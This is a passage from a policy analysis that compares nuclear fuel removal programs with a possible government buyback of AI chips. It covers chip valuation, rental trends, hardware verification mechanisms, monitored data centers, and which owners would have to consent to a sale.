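Spent fuel usually costs its owner money, because somebody has to guard it, keep it cool or dry, and eventually dispose of it. The 13.5 kg of uranium from Caracas would make about 86 kg of ordinary reactor fuel, worth $67,000 at the 1994 prices. That is almost certainly less than the voyage cost, and a chemical plant still has to separate the uranium from the rest of the fuel.

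Since 1996 the United States has charged wealthier countries a fee to take back their research reactor fuel and covered the cost for poorer ones. Venezuela received no reported payment and probably benefited anyway. In a large share of nuclear removals, the fair price was below zero because the government's offer to take the material away was itself the incentive.

A working chip can't have a negative price in the same way, because an owner who loses money by running it can switch it off and store it. But its price can fall close to zero, and a government might hope to wait until then to buy.

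### How long does a chip last?

The fair price of a chip depends on whether one measures how long it physically works, how long its owner's accountants say it lasts, what a second buyer would pay for it, or what a customer would pay to rent it.

A chip's physical life is longer than its accounting life. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes contracts to rent out A100s, the generation before the H100, until 2029. The hyperscalers spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against Nvidia's shares, argues that this will understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He may be right, but a chip's book value doesn't determine the price its owner would accept.

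In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, Tully (2026) reports that Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates argues that the chips have a useful life of about three years. Brightman accepts that the hardware can run for much longer, but each new generation does far more computing per watt, and the companies are short of electricity. By his figures, an H100 made $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, a return of −34%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, disagrees and puts the useful life of the company's chips and servers at five to six years.

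Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its operating costs, the cost of capital and the year's share of its purchase price. That test is sensible for an investor deciding whether to buy a chip but wrong for a government trying to buy it back, because the owner has already spent the purchase price and will keep the chip running as long as it rents for more than it costs to run.

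The difference could be large. Brightman's two percentages imply that the money tied up in the chip fell from about $26,000 in year two to $13,000 in year four, which matches a $33,000 chip written down over five years. If Brightman calculated the percentages that way, the "loss" in year four includes about $6,700 of write-down. Excluding the write-down, the chip would still bring in around $2,200 a year, and its owner would want to be paid for giving that up.

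*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that the second-hand market is too small to justify the long accounting lives Nvidia defends for its chips. Nvidia says that chips that no longer suit the largest training runs can be resold and used to answer users' requests. But it sells more than $115 billion of data center hardware a year, and few ordinary companies have the power, cooling and expertise to run that hardware second-hand. Most of the companies that do have old chips of their own to sell. New generations also arrive every twelve to eighteen months, before buyers have taken up the previous batch of used chips.

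Second-hand prices are hard to observe, so Princeton CITP used rents as a stand-in, reasoning that renting a chip gives most customers the same thing as buying a used one. In December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down about 70% from a peak above $8. Princeton CITP concluded that renters were paying little more than the cost of running the chips. It argued that old chips' prices were too low to justify depreciating them over five or six years, though it did not claim that they were worthless.

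### What happened to rents in 2026

Rents then went up. The rate for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies. Some customers renewed contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis sells market data and arranges some deals, so it has a stake in a busy market, but other measures also rose. Nvidia's finance chief said in May that H100 rents had risen 20% that year and A100 rents 15%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (2026).

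The recovery looks less dramatic in a longer series of prices from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges below cover the middle half of the market.

| Period | One-year H100 rent, per hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
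| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) states that an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. On these figures, that is overstated. The April 2026 rate was higher than at any time in 2025, about level with mid-2024, and well below early 2023. Using midpoints, rents fell by about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, but by only 8% a year from early 2023 to April 2026.

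Rental prices have climbed further since. In November an index from the data firm Silicon Data stood at about $3.11 an hour, nearly 60% higher than a year before but still below its starting level in September 2024, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) in the Chinese-language daily 星島日報. CoreWeave's chief executive said that prices for its A100 and H100 families had risen by 30% to 50% in a single quarter. Nvidia's shares had meanwhile lost almost half their value since October, so investors and renters seemed to have different expectations about the future.

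These measures don't agree closely. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The measures can also change quickly. An index from the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in one month (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). None of these short-term rates is directly comparable with SemiAnalysis' one-year contracts, for which customers typically pay a quarter in advance.

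In Ornn's September figures, Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so that is $2.70 per H100-equivalent, compared with $3.28 for the H100 itself. Customers were paying more per unit of computing on the older chip, presumably because they could not get the newer one.

### What would make prices fall again?

Princeton CITP and Brightman both assume that electricity is the scarce resource. If a company's data center is full and it can't get more power, each old chip uses electricity that a new one could put to better use, so the company has to replace the old chip. That assumption was reasonable for 2024 and 2025, but CNAS found that by 2026 the supply of chips had become the tightest limit for companies planning to expand. When new chips are unavailable, an old chip isn't taking power from a new one, so it pays to run any chip that still works.

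Manufacturers can't quickly make up the shortage. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, and the memory companies all invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three main memory producers, has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Meta has already decided to keep some older data centers running longer than planned.

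Cheaper uses for old hardware may also help it keep its value. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give older chips a second use. It estimates that a task costs about a fifth as much on the cheapest suitable open-weight model as on a comparable closed one. Ornn has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on chip prices.

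The shortage could end as memory shortages have before, with too many factories opening at once. Rents may also overstate demand for the chips. 星島日報 cites a suggestion that lenders had become warier of accepting chips as collateral, which pushed would-be buyers into renting. The evidence from 2026 shows that an H100 isn't bound to be nearly worthless after three years, but not that it will hold its price for another four.

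### Pricing a working chip

An owner who sells a chip gives up its future rent and saves the cost of running it. A fair price is the sum of those yearly surpluses, with later years discounted because money now is worth more than money later:

price = Σ *h* × *u* × (*r*ₜ − *c*) ÷ (1 + *d*)ᵗ, for each year *t* from 1 to *T*.

Here *h* is the number of hours in a year (8,760), *u* the share of those hours the chip is rented, *r*ₜ the hourly rent in year *t*, *c* the hourly running cost, *d* the discount rate and *T* the number of years left.

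This example uses SemiAnalysis' March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour. The other inputs are illustrative guesses: a running cost of $0.80 an hour, 80% use, a 10% discount rate and four years of remaining life. In the first year, the chip earns $1.55 an hour after running costs for 80% of the year's 8,760 hours, or about $10,900. If rents stay flat, it earns that every year and is worth $34,400 today. If rents fall by 30% a year, they go from $2.35 to $1.65, $1.15 and $0.81. The fourth year's rent barely covers the running cost, and the chip is worth $16,600 today.

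The table adds the two rates of decline from SemiAnalysis' records. The last column multiplies each price by the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026.

| Yearly change in rent | One H100 | 15 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | $16,600 | $250 billion |
| −21% | $21,200 | $320 billion |
| −8% | $29,000 | $430 billion |
| None | $34,400 | $520 billion |

Other assumptions matter nearly as much. If the owner pays the running cost even in hours when nobody rents the chip, the range drops to between $13,100 and $30,000. With November's rent of $3.11, it rises to between $27,800 and $51,300. The top of that range is well above the roughly $31,000 that a new H100 cost in 2025. A shortage could push the price that high, but the rent also pays for networking, buildings and staff. Unless the $0.80 covers all of those, the formula overstates the price of the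 chip alone.

The price of a chip swings more than its rent because running costs don't move with the market. If rents are expected to stay flat, the October 2025 rate of $1.70 gives a price of $20,000. Five months later, rents were 38% higher and the price was 72% higher. A government that had fixed its offer in October would have found few willing sellers in March, and one that fixed its offer at a peak would overpay once prices fell. The Russian agreement could use a three-year average of market prices because enriched uranium was the same product at the end of the three years, whereas three years may be most of a chip's working life.

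### The bill for the stock, or for part of it

Even $250 billion is far more than the budget for nuclear removal. *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nikitin, 2024) gives the budget of the American office responsible for that work as $496 million for fiscal 2024, with a request of $377 million for 2025. The money also pays for converting reactors and disposing of surplus American plutonium. If the office spent its whole 2024 budget on chips every year, it would need between 500 and 1,050 years to buy 15 million H100-equivalents.

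The gap is somewhat less absurd when compared with the industry's own spending. CNAS puts the planned capital spending of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at almost $700 billion for 2026, most of it on AI. A government could in principle raise a few hundred billion dollars, as some have in banking crises. But that would be a step for a national emergency, and no nonproliferation office could fund it from its ordinary budget.

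These totals are rough. The stock had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by May, which would bring the range to $330 billion to $690 billion. Multiplying by H100-equivalents also assumes that every unit of computing earns the same, but an H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, rented for 39% more on Ornn's September figures. The last column also assumes that the government could buy millions of chips without raising the price. In practice, each purchase would leave fewer chips to rent and lead the remaining owners to hold out for more.

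A program aimed at small or untracked holdings would cost far less. At the same prices, a cluster of sixteen H100s, the threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is worth between $270,000 and $550,000. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes were smuggled into China would cost between $11 billion and $23 billion. That is roughly what the United States paid for Russia's uranium, but here the sellers would be people who had broken the law to get the chips.

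The net cost of a buyback depends on what the government does with the chips as well as on the price it pays. USEC could resell its uranium, and a government that moved chips to a monitored site could rent them out and recover much of its money. If the government paid only for the move and let owners keep the chips and the rental income, it would only have to cover transport, new space and some compensation for the inconvenience. Destroying the chips would cost the most, because the government would pay full price and recover only their scrap value.

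### The cost of waiting

A finance ministry has an obvious reason to wait if chips lose value. If prices fall 30% a year, a chip costs 49% as much after two years, and the most cautious estimate for the whole stock drops from $250 billion to about $120 billion, assuming nobody adds to it.

During those two years, however, researchers would find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, a chip can do nine times as much useful work after two years as it can now. The government would then pay half as much for a chip that was nine times as useful to anyone trying to evade it.

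Whether that is a bargain depends on what the government wants. Waiting lowers the price per unit of useful work removed by about 95%. But a buyback meant to prevent secret training has to limit what people can do with the chips that remain, and that grows ninefold during the wait, so sixteen chips would match 144 of today's. To keep owners at the capability that the draft treaty's limit of sixteen chips allows now, governments would have to lower the limit to one or two chips and search for clusters that inspectors have little hope of finding.

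The threefold gain is at the low end of published estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, or 9 to 3,600 over two years. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty, but takes the range from several separate studies. At the top of the range, less than a hundredth of an H100 could, after two years, do what sixteen H100s do now, which would put ordinary home computers within reach of the limit. Barnett says that limits on computing would probably become unworkable once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

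The conclusion is the same for every estimate in that range. With prices falling 30% a year, a chip's usefulness grows faster than its price falls as long as efficiency improves by more than about 1.4 times a year, and even the lowest estimate is twice that. But how long a government could wait depends on the estimate. If efficiency improves three times a year, a delay of a few months would be harmful but tolerable, while at sixty times a year, a program that took two years to negotiate would be out of date before it started.

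The same efficiency gains limit what buying early can achieve. Suppose a government bought and destroyed half the world's chips, at a cost of $125 billion or more, and nobody made any more. If efficiency tripled every year, the remaining half would match the full stock's original capability in less than eight months. If efficiency rose sixtyfold a year, that would take two months. A one-time purchase would therefore only cause a delay, and someone would have to decide how much that delay is worth.

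The efficiency gain may also not bring the 30% fall. If a chip can do nine times as much useful work, customers may be willing to pay more for it. CNAS notes that efficiency gains have not reduced total demand for computing, because people keep finding more to do with it. In 2026, methods improved and rents rose, so a government that had waited that year for a discount would have paid more.

Two things could weaken the case for acting quickly. First, a gain measured on very large training runs might not carry over fully to a small hidden cluster, whose owners would also have to learn the new methods. Second, under Plan A the monitored data centers would use the better methods too, so those methods alone would not let a covert project catch up. A halt would not offer that protection, and Barnett expects any halt longer than a few months to need some limits on research.

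Russia could take twenty years to deliver its uranium because a kilogram delivered in 2013 was no more useful in a bomb than it had been in 1993. A chip buyback on the same schedule would outlast several generations of hardware, and the government would need to know long before it ended whether the research limits were holding.

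## What would the owner lose by giving it up?

Many research reactor operators could give up their highly enriched uranium (HEU) and lose very little. Some had already closed their reactors, and others could switch to low-enriched uranium (LEU) and continue nearly the same work. An owner who gives up AI chips loses the computing power they provide, and it is much less clear what a government could offer in their place.

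By the end of fiscal 2025, the Department of Energy had converted or confirmed the closure of 111 research reactors and isotope plants that used HEU. More than 70 reactors have switched to LEU, according to *Fact check*, a page from the FRM II research reactor near Munich. If the two counts cover the same sites, roughly a third of the cases were closures, where the owner no longer had a facility that used the fuel.

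### How a reactor changes fuel

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments rather than electricity. Scientists can now use LEU for much of the research that once required HEU, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*.

A conversion starts with a problem of space. The new fuel has to fit where the old fuel did, because a different shape would mean rebuilding parts of the reactor. But a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% contains far more uranium-235 than a kilogram enriched to 19.75%, a typical level for LEU research fuel. To supply the same uranium-235, the LEU fuel needs

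93 ÷ 19.75 ≈ 4.7

times as much uranium in the same volume. For many reactors, engineers managed this with uranium silicide, a dense compound that manufacturers mix into aluminium plates. The most powerful reactors need something denser still, and the main candidates are alloys of uranium and molybdenum.

The next step is qualification, which means proving to a regulator that the fuel will survive inside a reactor. Each round of tests depends on the one before and takes four to six years, with one to two years for design, one for manufacturing, one for irradiation and cooling, and one to two for examining the results.

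FRM II's experience shows how long this can take. Its 2003 licence required a switch to fuel below 50% enrichment by the end of 2010, if a suitable fuel existed. The leading candidate was a uranium-molybdenum alloy powder in aluminium. Test plates swelled and burst in late 2004, and improved versions also fell short around 2013. The Technical University of Munich (TUM), which runs the reactor, then put more of its effort into a solid sheet of the alloy. TUM (2025) reported in December that plates of the new LEU fuel had survived two operating cycles in a Belgian test reactor. As of 2026, regulators had still not qualified the fuel for reactors of this kind.

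Someone then has to make the replacement fuel. For two cores at Kyoto University, a Korean institute turned the alloy into powder, and the French company Framatome pressed it into hundreds of pieces with aluminium cladding. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes a decade of work by four countries. The facility had paused operations in 2021, and after the new fuel was in place it still needed the Japanese regulator's permission to restart.

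Finally, the operator unloads the old core, and a removal team obtains the permits, packs the HEU and ships it away, much as in Caracas. A converted reactor needs no more HEU, so the team doesn't have to return for more.

The loss of performance is usually modest. FRM II's operators expect its neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a given area each second, to fall by at most 10%, averaged over its instruments. An experiment that now needs nine days of neutrons would need ten. The German and Bavarian governments are paying for most of the conversion, so the university spends little of its own money.

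### The reactors that still use HEU

Eight high-performance reactors outside Russia still run on uranium enriched to 93%, by FRM II's count.

| Reactor | Country | First ran | Thermal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Research Reactor | United States | 1958 | 6 MW |
| Belgian Reactor 2 | Belgium | 1961 | 100 MW |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor | United States | 1965 | 100 MW |
| University of Missouri Research Reactor | United States | 1966 | 10 MW |
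| National Bureau of Standards Reactor | United States | 1967 | 20 MW |
| Advanced Test Reactor | United States | 1967 | 250 MW |
| High Flux Reactor, Institut Laue-Langevin | France | 1971 | 58 MW |
| FRM II | Germany | 2004 | 20 MW |

Five of the eight are in the United States, which has spent decades asking other countries to give up HEU. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* explains that no approved LEU fuel meets the demands of many of the remaining reactors. In June 2026 the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, was still meeting with NNSA about how to qualify an LEU fuel for three of those reactors, according to *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026).

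Pressure to give up HEU has achieved little where no substitute fuel was available. A German environmental group sued to stop FRM II from using HEU during the transition, but Germany's highest administrative court rejected its last appeal, according to FRM II. A 2016 report from the US National Academies suggested, as a compromise, that American reactors look into using existing silicide fuel at the lowest practical enrichment while they waited for the new fuel. Some countries, especially Russia, also face obstacles to conversion unrelated to engineering, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

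### Is HEU useless to everyone else?

HEU still has civilian uses, and the US government has reserved 20 tonnes of it for research reactors and medical isotopes. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report from the office that audits the government for Congress, found that this supply should last until 2040.

Medicine used to need HEU as well. Producers irradiated it to make molybdenum-99, an isotope used in millions of diagnostic scans a year, and consumed about 40 to 50 kg annually around 2000. NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026) reports that all the major producers have now switched to LEU. The change came years late, since governments had promised in 2012 to finish by 2015, but the producers still supply hospitals with the isotope.

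The uranium from Venezuela also has a future use as high-assay LEU for new reactor designs. The Department of Energy announced in February 2026 that it would resume uranium recovery at the Savannah River Site but did not say when, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The Venezuelan load will yield about 14 kg at most, while the used fuel already at the site could yield up to 19 tonnes. GAO reports that the department expects to have 21.2 tonnes of high-assay LEU for reactor developers by the end of 2028 and that demand will probably exceed the supply.

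Surplus plutonium has gone from waste to fuel more abruptly. The United States stopped diluting it for disposal in May 2025 and offered it to industry, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). The Department of Energy has identified 19.7 tonnes that companies could use. That is 2.7 times the weight of all the material the removal program has dealt with since 1996, and enough for more than 2,400 bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kg each.

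Disposal has not stopped entirely. The department still has legal obligations to South Carolina and will dilute plutonium there that neither industry nor the weapons program wants. Congress gave the department's plutonium management program $147 million for fiscal 2026, the same as the year before. The administration has requested $79 million for 2027, mostly because it is moving a processing line at Los Alamos to the weapons program.

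In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) described its negotiations with companies as advanced. Experts told Scientific American that the plan to give start-ups plutonium was risky, and the United States has none of the mixed-oxide reactors that could burn the material (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*). In September, environmental groups wrote a letter demanding a public review (nuclear-news, 2026, *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*).

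The plutonium itself had not changed. A stock is surplus only while nobody has a better use for it, and the removal programs did well partly because they dealt with owners who had no better use for their material. Because rental prices for chips were rising in 2026, few working chips were surplus.

### The same chip does everything

Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, whatever its owner intends to do with it. Chips have no equivalent measurement. The same H100 can help train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) one week and run a customer chatbot or a climate simulation the next. An inspector who took the chip apart couldn't tell which of these it had been used for.

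Kahn and Horowitz, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), object to the nuclear model partly because AI is useful in almost every industry and most of its uses are commercial. Nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use, they argue, is in weapons, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. They also argue that governments can't withhold any AI input as they withhold plutonium, because smugglers move chips, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number anyone needs. In their view, even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They would rather govern AI through standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

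The point about general usefulness matters most for a buyback. A government can restrict enrichment without affecting how anyone uses electricity, but taking chips away affects every kind of work that runs on them. The point about withholding is less clear-cut. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling comes to only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but that amount would add more than half to what Chinese companies hold openly.

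One reply is that governments don't need to control most chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that only a handful of developers work at the frontier, typically with more than 100,000 H100s. Rules could cover those developers and exempt startups and universities. High-end AI chips were also less than 0.00025% of chips made in 2023, so controls on them need not affect phones or cars.

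This deals with much of the worry about ordinary users. It does less for the large owners, whose clusters also earn money from customers, and it assumes that small clusters will stay harmless. Aarne and Petrie (2025) defend that assumption in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They argue that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips, so large developers should stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences. Their argument is reasonable while the large developers keep working, but not under a halt like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

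Size is also a property of a cluster rather than of a chip, so an owner can change it by connecting more chips. A government that wants to leave ordinary work alone therefore has to know how people are using their chips, or find a substitute that can do ordinary work but not more dangerous work.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

The closest physical counterpart to LEU might be a chip with poor connections to other chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, while a small group can answer a user's question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal to keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte a second. The owner would keep a machine good for most commercial work.

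Nobody makes such a chip, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Training methods that need less communication are also improving quickly. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but each such advance would weaken a limit on connections, whereas the enrichment level of 19% uranium doesn't change.

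Aarne and Petrie's alternative doesn't change the chip's speed but adds a second processor to monitor it, inside a casing designed to detect tampering. All data going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this guarantee processor. It could count the chip's operations and produce a signed record that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. In a stricter version, it would block a forbidden run, or stop the chip from working unless somebody renewed its licence.

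What the owner gives up depends on the version. If it only keeps records, the owner can still run anything but has to answer for it afterwards. If it requires licences, whoever issues them can shut down the owner's business, and few governments would let a rival have that power. The added hardware might take up little of the chip. One design that Ansari reviews scatters 10,000 small locks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. That is about 400 million transistors in total, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

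Parts of this already exist. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner, and it can prove which firmware it is running. But Ansari's review, from April 2026, classes both trustworthy operation counters and built-in off-switches as still needing research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. The total, five and a half to eight years, is about as long as one or two rounds of fuel testing. Reactor designers could wait that long because their reactors run for half a century, but several generations of chips would go on sale before the new ones became widespread.

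Security is the largest difference from LEU. An owner needs an enrichment plant to make bomb material from LEU, but needs only a way past the casing or the software to misuse a guaranteed chip. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into Intel's SGX, an older technology for sealing off code. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early casings to hold against someone with unlimited access to the device, so they would add a register of chips, random inspections and tests of new devices.

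They give an example of how far such tests can be relied on. If inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in every 1,000, and a cheat slips in *n* compromised ones, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Random tests have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, but under 10% if there are 100. A secret training run would need many compromised devices, so the tests have a fair chance of exposing it. But stealing a powerful model might take only one, which random tests would almost certainly miss.

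### Retrofitting chips already sold

New designs don't change the chips already installed, which are the ones a buyback is meant to deal with. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records. After that, they write, some "could hopefully also be recalled and retrofitted" with guarantees. They don't explain how a workshop would fit a secure casing around a finished server, or who would pay for the server's downtime.

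A software retrofit would be much easier, and the leading candidate is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. If the answer returns after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within

½ × 0.010 s × 300,000 km/s = 1,500 km.

Servers in different places can narrow this down. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari also rates the software version as achievable in the near term, partly because H100s already have the secure hardware to sign the replies.

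The owner would keep the chip and all its performance. But a location check shows only where a chip is, so it could expose smuggling but would miss a forbidden training run in an approved building. The H100 also has counters that record its operations, and an update could make the chip report their readings. However, Nvidia designed those counters to find faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari considers them good enough for cooperative companies but the weakest choice against an adversary.

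For chips that nobody refits, Aarne and Petrie suggest registration, random visits and limits on cluster size. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, which governments would struggle to recall. That would permanently leave some computing power outside the system, which they accept because they expect the most powerful models to need far more.

### Keeping the chips in a monitored building

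The third possible substitute is remote access, which already has a large market. An owner could move chips to a building that inspectors watch and use them over the internet, as cloud customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so for companies like them the change might require only a new clause in a contract.

Ansari rates cloud providers' control over access as deployable now. Providers already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power, because they need this for billing. They can suspend an account through the same system. Physical inspection needs no new technology either, and cameras and guards make it much harder to open a chip unnoticed than in the owner's basement.

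It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software trained on cluster records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs in a building are training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about fifty other jobs, so inspectors would need another way to tell them apart. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy drops when customers split a run among several providers.

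The owner would keep the computing power and could keep legal title and the income, but would lose control. Whoever runs the building can cut off access, and its staff may be able to see what is on the machines. A company that rents computing power from Amazon already accepts both risks. A military laboratory, or a Chinese company whose chips would go to an American site, might refuse at any price.

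Trusted execution environments could hide a customer's data from the building's staff, but they would also hide a forbidden training run from the inspectors. To avoid this, the chip would have to prove what kind of work it was doing without revealing the work itself. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, and according to Ansari's review, the H100's secure mode doesn't yet cover several chips working together.

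## Who would have to agree to sell?

Buying AI chips, or moving them into a monitored building, requires someone's consent. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), that consent usually came from a government, because the state owned the material, owned the institute that kept it, or licensed the institute's operator. One agreement could cover a country's whole stock. A single cluster of AI chips, by contrast, may have an owner, a lender, a landlord, an operator and a tenant, and a sale could break contracts among all of them.

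### How states sold their uranium

In 1993 Vitaly Mette, the director of a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan, offered to sell an American diplomat about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium. Soviet engineers had made it for submarine reactors, and Moscow had apparently forgotten about it after the project ended in 1981. President Nursultan Nazarbaev did not object to its removal. In the autumn of 1994, 31 American specialists spent nearly a month packing 581 kg into barrels, then flew it to the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

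The price is still secret. RFE/RL reports that it is believed to have been tens of millions of dollars, while PBS estimates $10 million to $20 million in cash and aid. The load would have cost about $13.8 million at the roughly $23,800 a kilogram implied by Russia's 1994 contract, so Kazakhstan may well have received close to a market price.

Ukraine took longer to persuade. In 2008, Potter and Nurick's *The Hard Cases* described an institute in Kharkiv that held up to 75 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. In 2004, the security service, three ministries and the Academy of Sciences had jointly decided that the country needed this uranium and should keep it. Potter and Nurick thought American officials were too inclined to treat such refusals as technical problems. In earlier removals, holders had worried about future fuel supply and losing their place in international research, and some had wanted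 help with spent fuel and waste.

In 2010 President Viktor Yanukovych promised Barack Obama that Ukraine would remove all of its HEU within two years, and he kept the promise. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2012) lists 234 kg removed from three sites, including 25 kg from a university in Sevastopol. In exchange, the United States supplied low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel and agreed to build a neutron source, a research machine that can also make medical isotopes, at the Kharkiv institute. Russia's TASS news agency put the American aid at more than $60 million. That is over $250,000 a kilogram, more than ten times the 1994 price, for a load that included 56 kg in spent fuel.

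Belarus agreed to a similar exchange in December 2010, promising to give up its highly enriched uranium in return for LEU fuel, though President Alexander Lukashenko had called the uranium a national treasure. South Korea agreed to invite Belarus to a 2012 summit on nuclear security once the uranium was gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Belarus Agrees to Give Up HEU Stockpile*. The United States then imposed economic sanctions over the violent suppression of Lukashenko's opponents, and in August 2011 Belarus suspended talks on the exchange.

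About 85 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) had already left Belarus when an unrelated dispute ended the sale. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Belarus suspends HEU removal talks with the United States* (2011) cites reports of an original stock of about 230 kg, which would leave about 145 kg, although NTI lists at least 170 kg at one institute.

South Africa never agreed to sell the roughly 220 kg of HEU it holds from the bombs that the apartheid government built and later dismantled. Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma in 2011 and again in 2013, offering LEU worth $5 million in exchange, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. The offer came to about $22,700 a kilogram, nearly the 1994 price but well below the $34,000 that Russia averaged over twenty years.

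A better price might not have persuaded South Africa to sell. The Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* describes American officials as partly baffled by the refusals. In IOL's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country*, minister Maite Nkoana-Mashabane insisted that South Africa was "not about to be handing over any of our material" and that it would be kept safely in the new, democratic country.

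The removal program's totals come disproportionately from willing sellers. By May 2008 it had returned about 604 kg of Russian-origin fuel from ten countries. Potter and Nurick report that American officials called these cases "low-hanging fruit".

### What Iran will not sell

Before American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. Inspectors have not been able to verify how much survived or where it is, and a new war began in February 2026.

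A bargain looked possible for a few weeks. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. American officials read out a text under which the uranium would, at minimum, be downblended on site under IAEA supervision, according to Gulf News' *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026). The text also provided for a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction, though one official stressed that the United States would not have to pay any of it.

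The 60 days ran out in August without a deal. Ravid (2026) reported in *Trump offers Iran economic relief for concrete nuclear concessions* that by late September the United States was willing to ease sanctions and release frozen funds in return for concrete nuclear steps, but the two sides still disagreed about who should act first. A draft framework described in The New Indian Express' *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days* (2026) included sending the uranium to a third country. Kazakhstan has offered to store it at the plant Mette once ran.

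Iran has ruled out letting its enriched uranium leave the country. The head of its national security council said that Iran "will not remove a single atom" (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 11 November 2026). On 5 December, the foreign minister said talks could resume if Washington was serious, and called the June memorandum an available basis for them (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). These positions are compatible, since diluting the uranium inside Iran would not require removing it. So far, though, Iran has neither shipped nor diluted the stock under any agreement.

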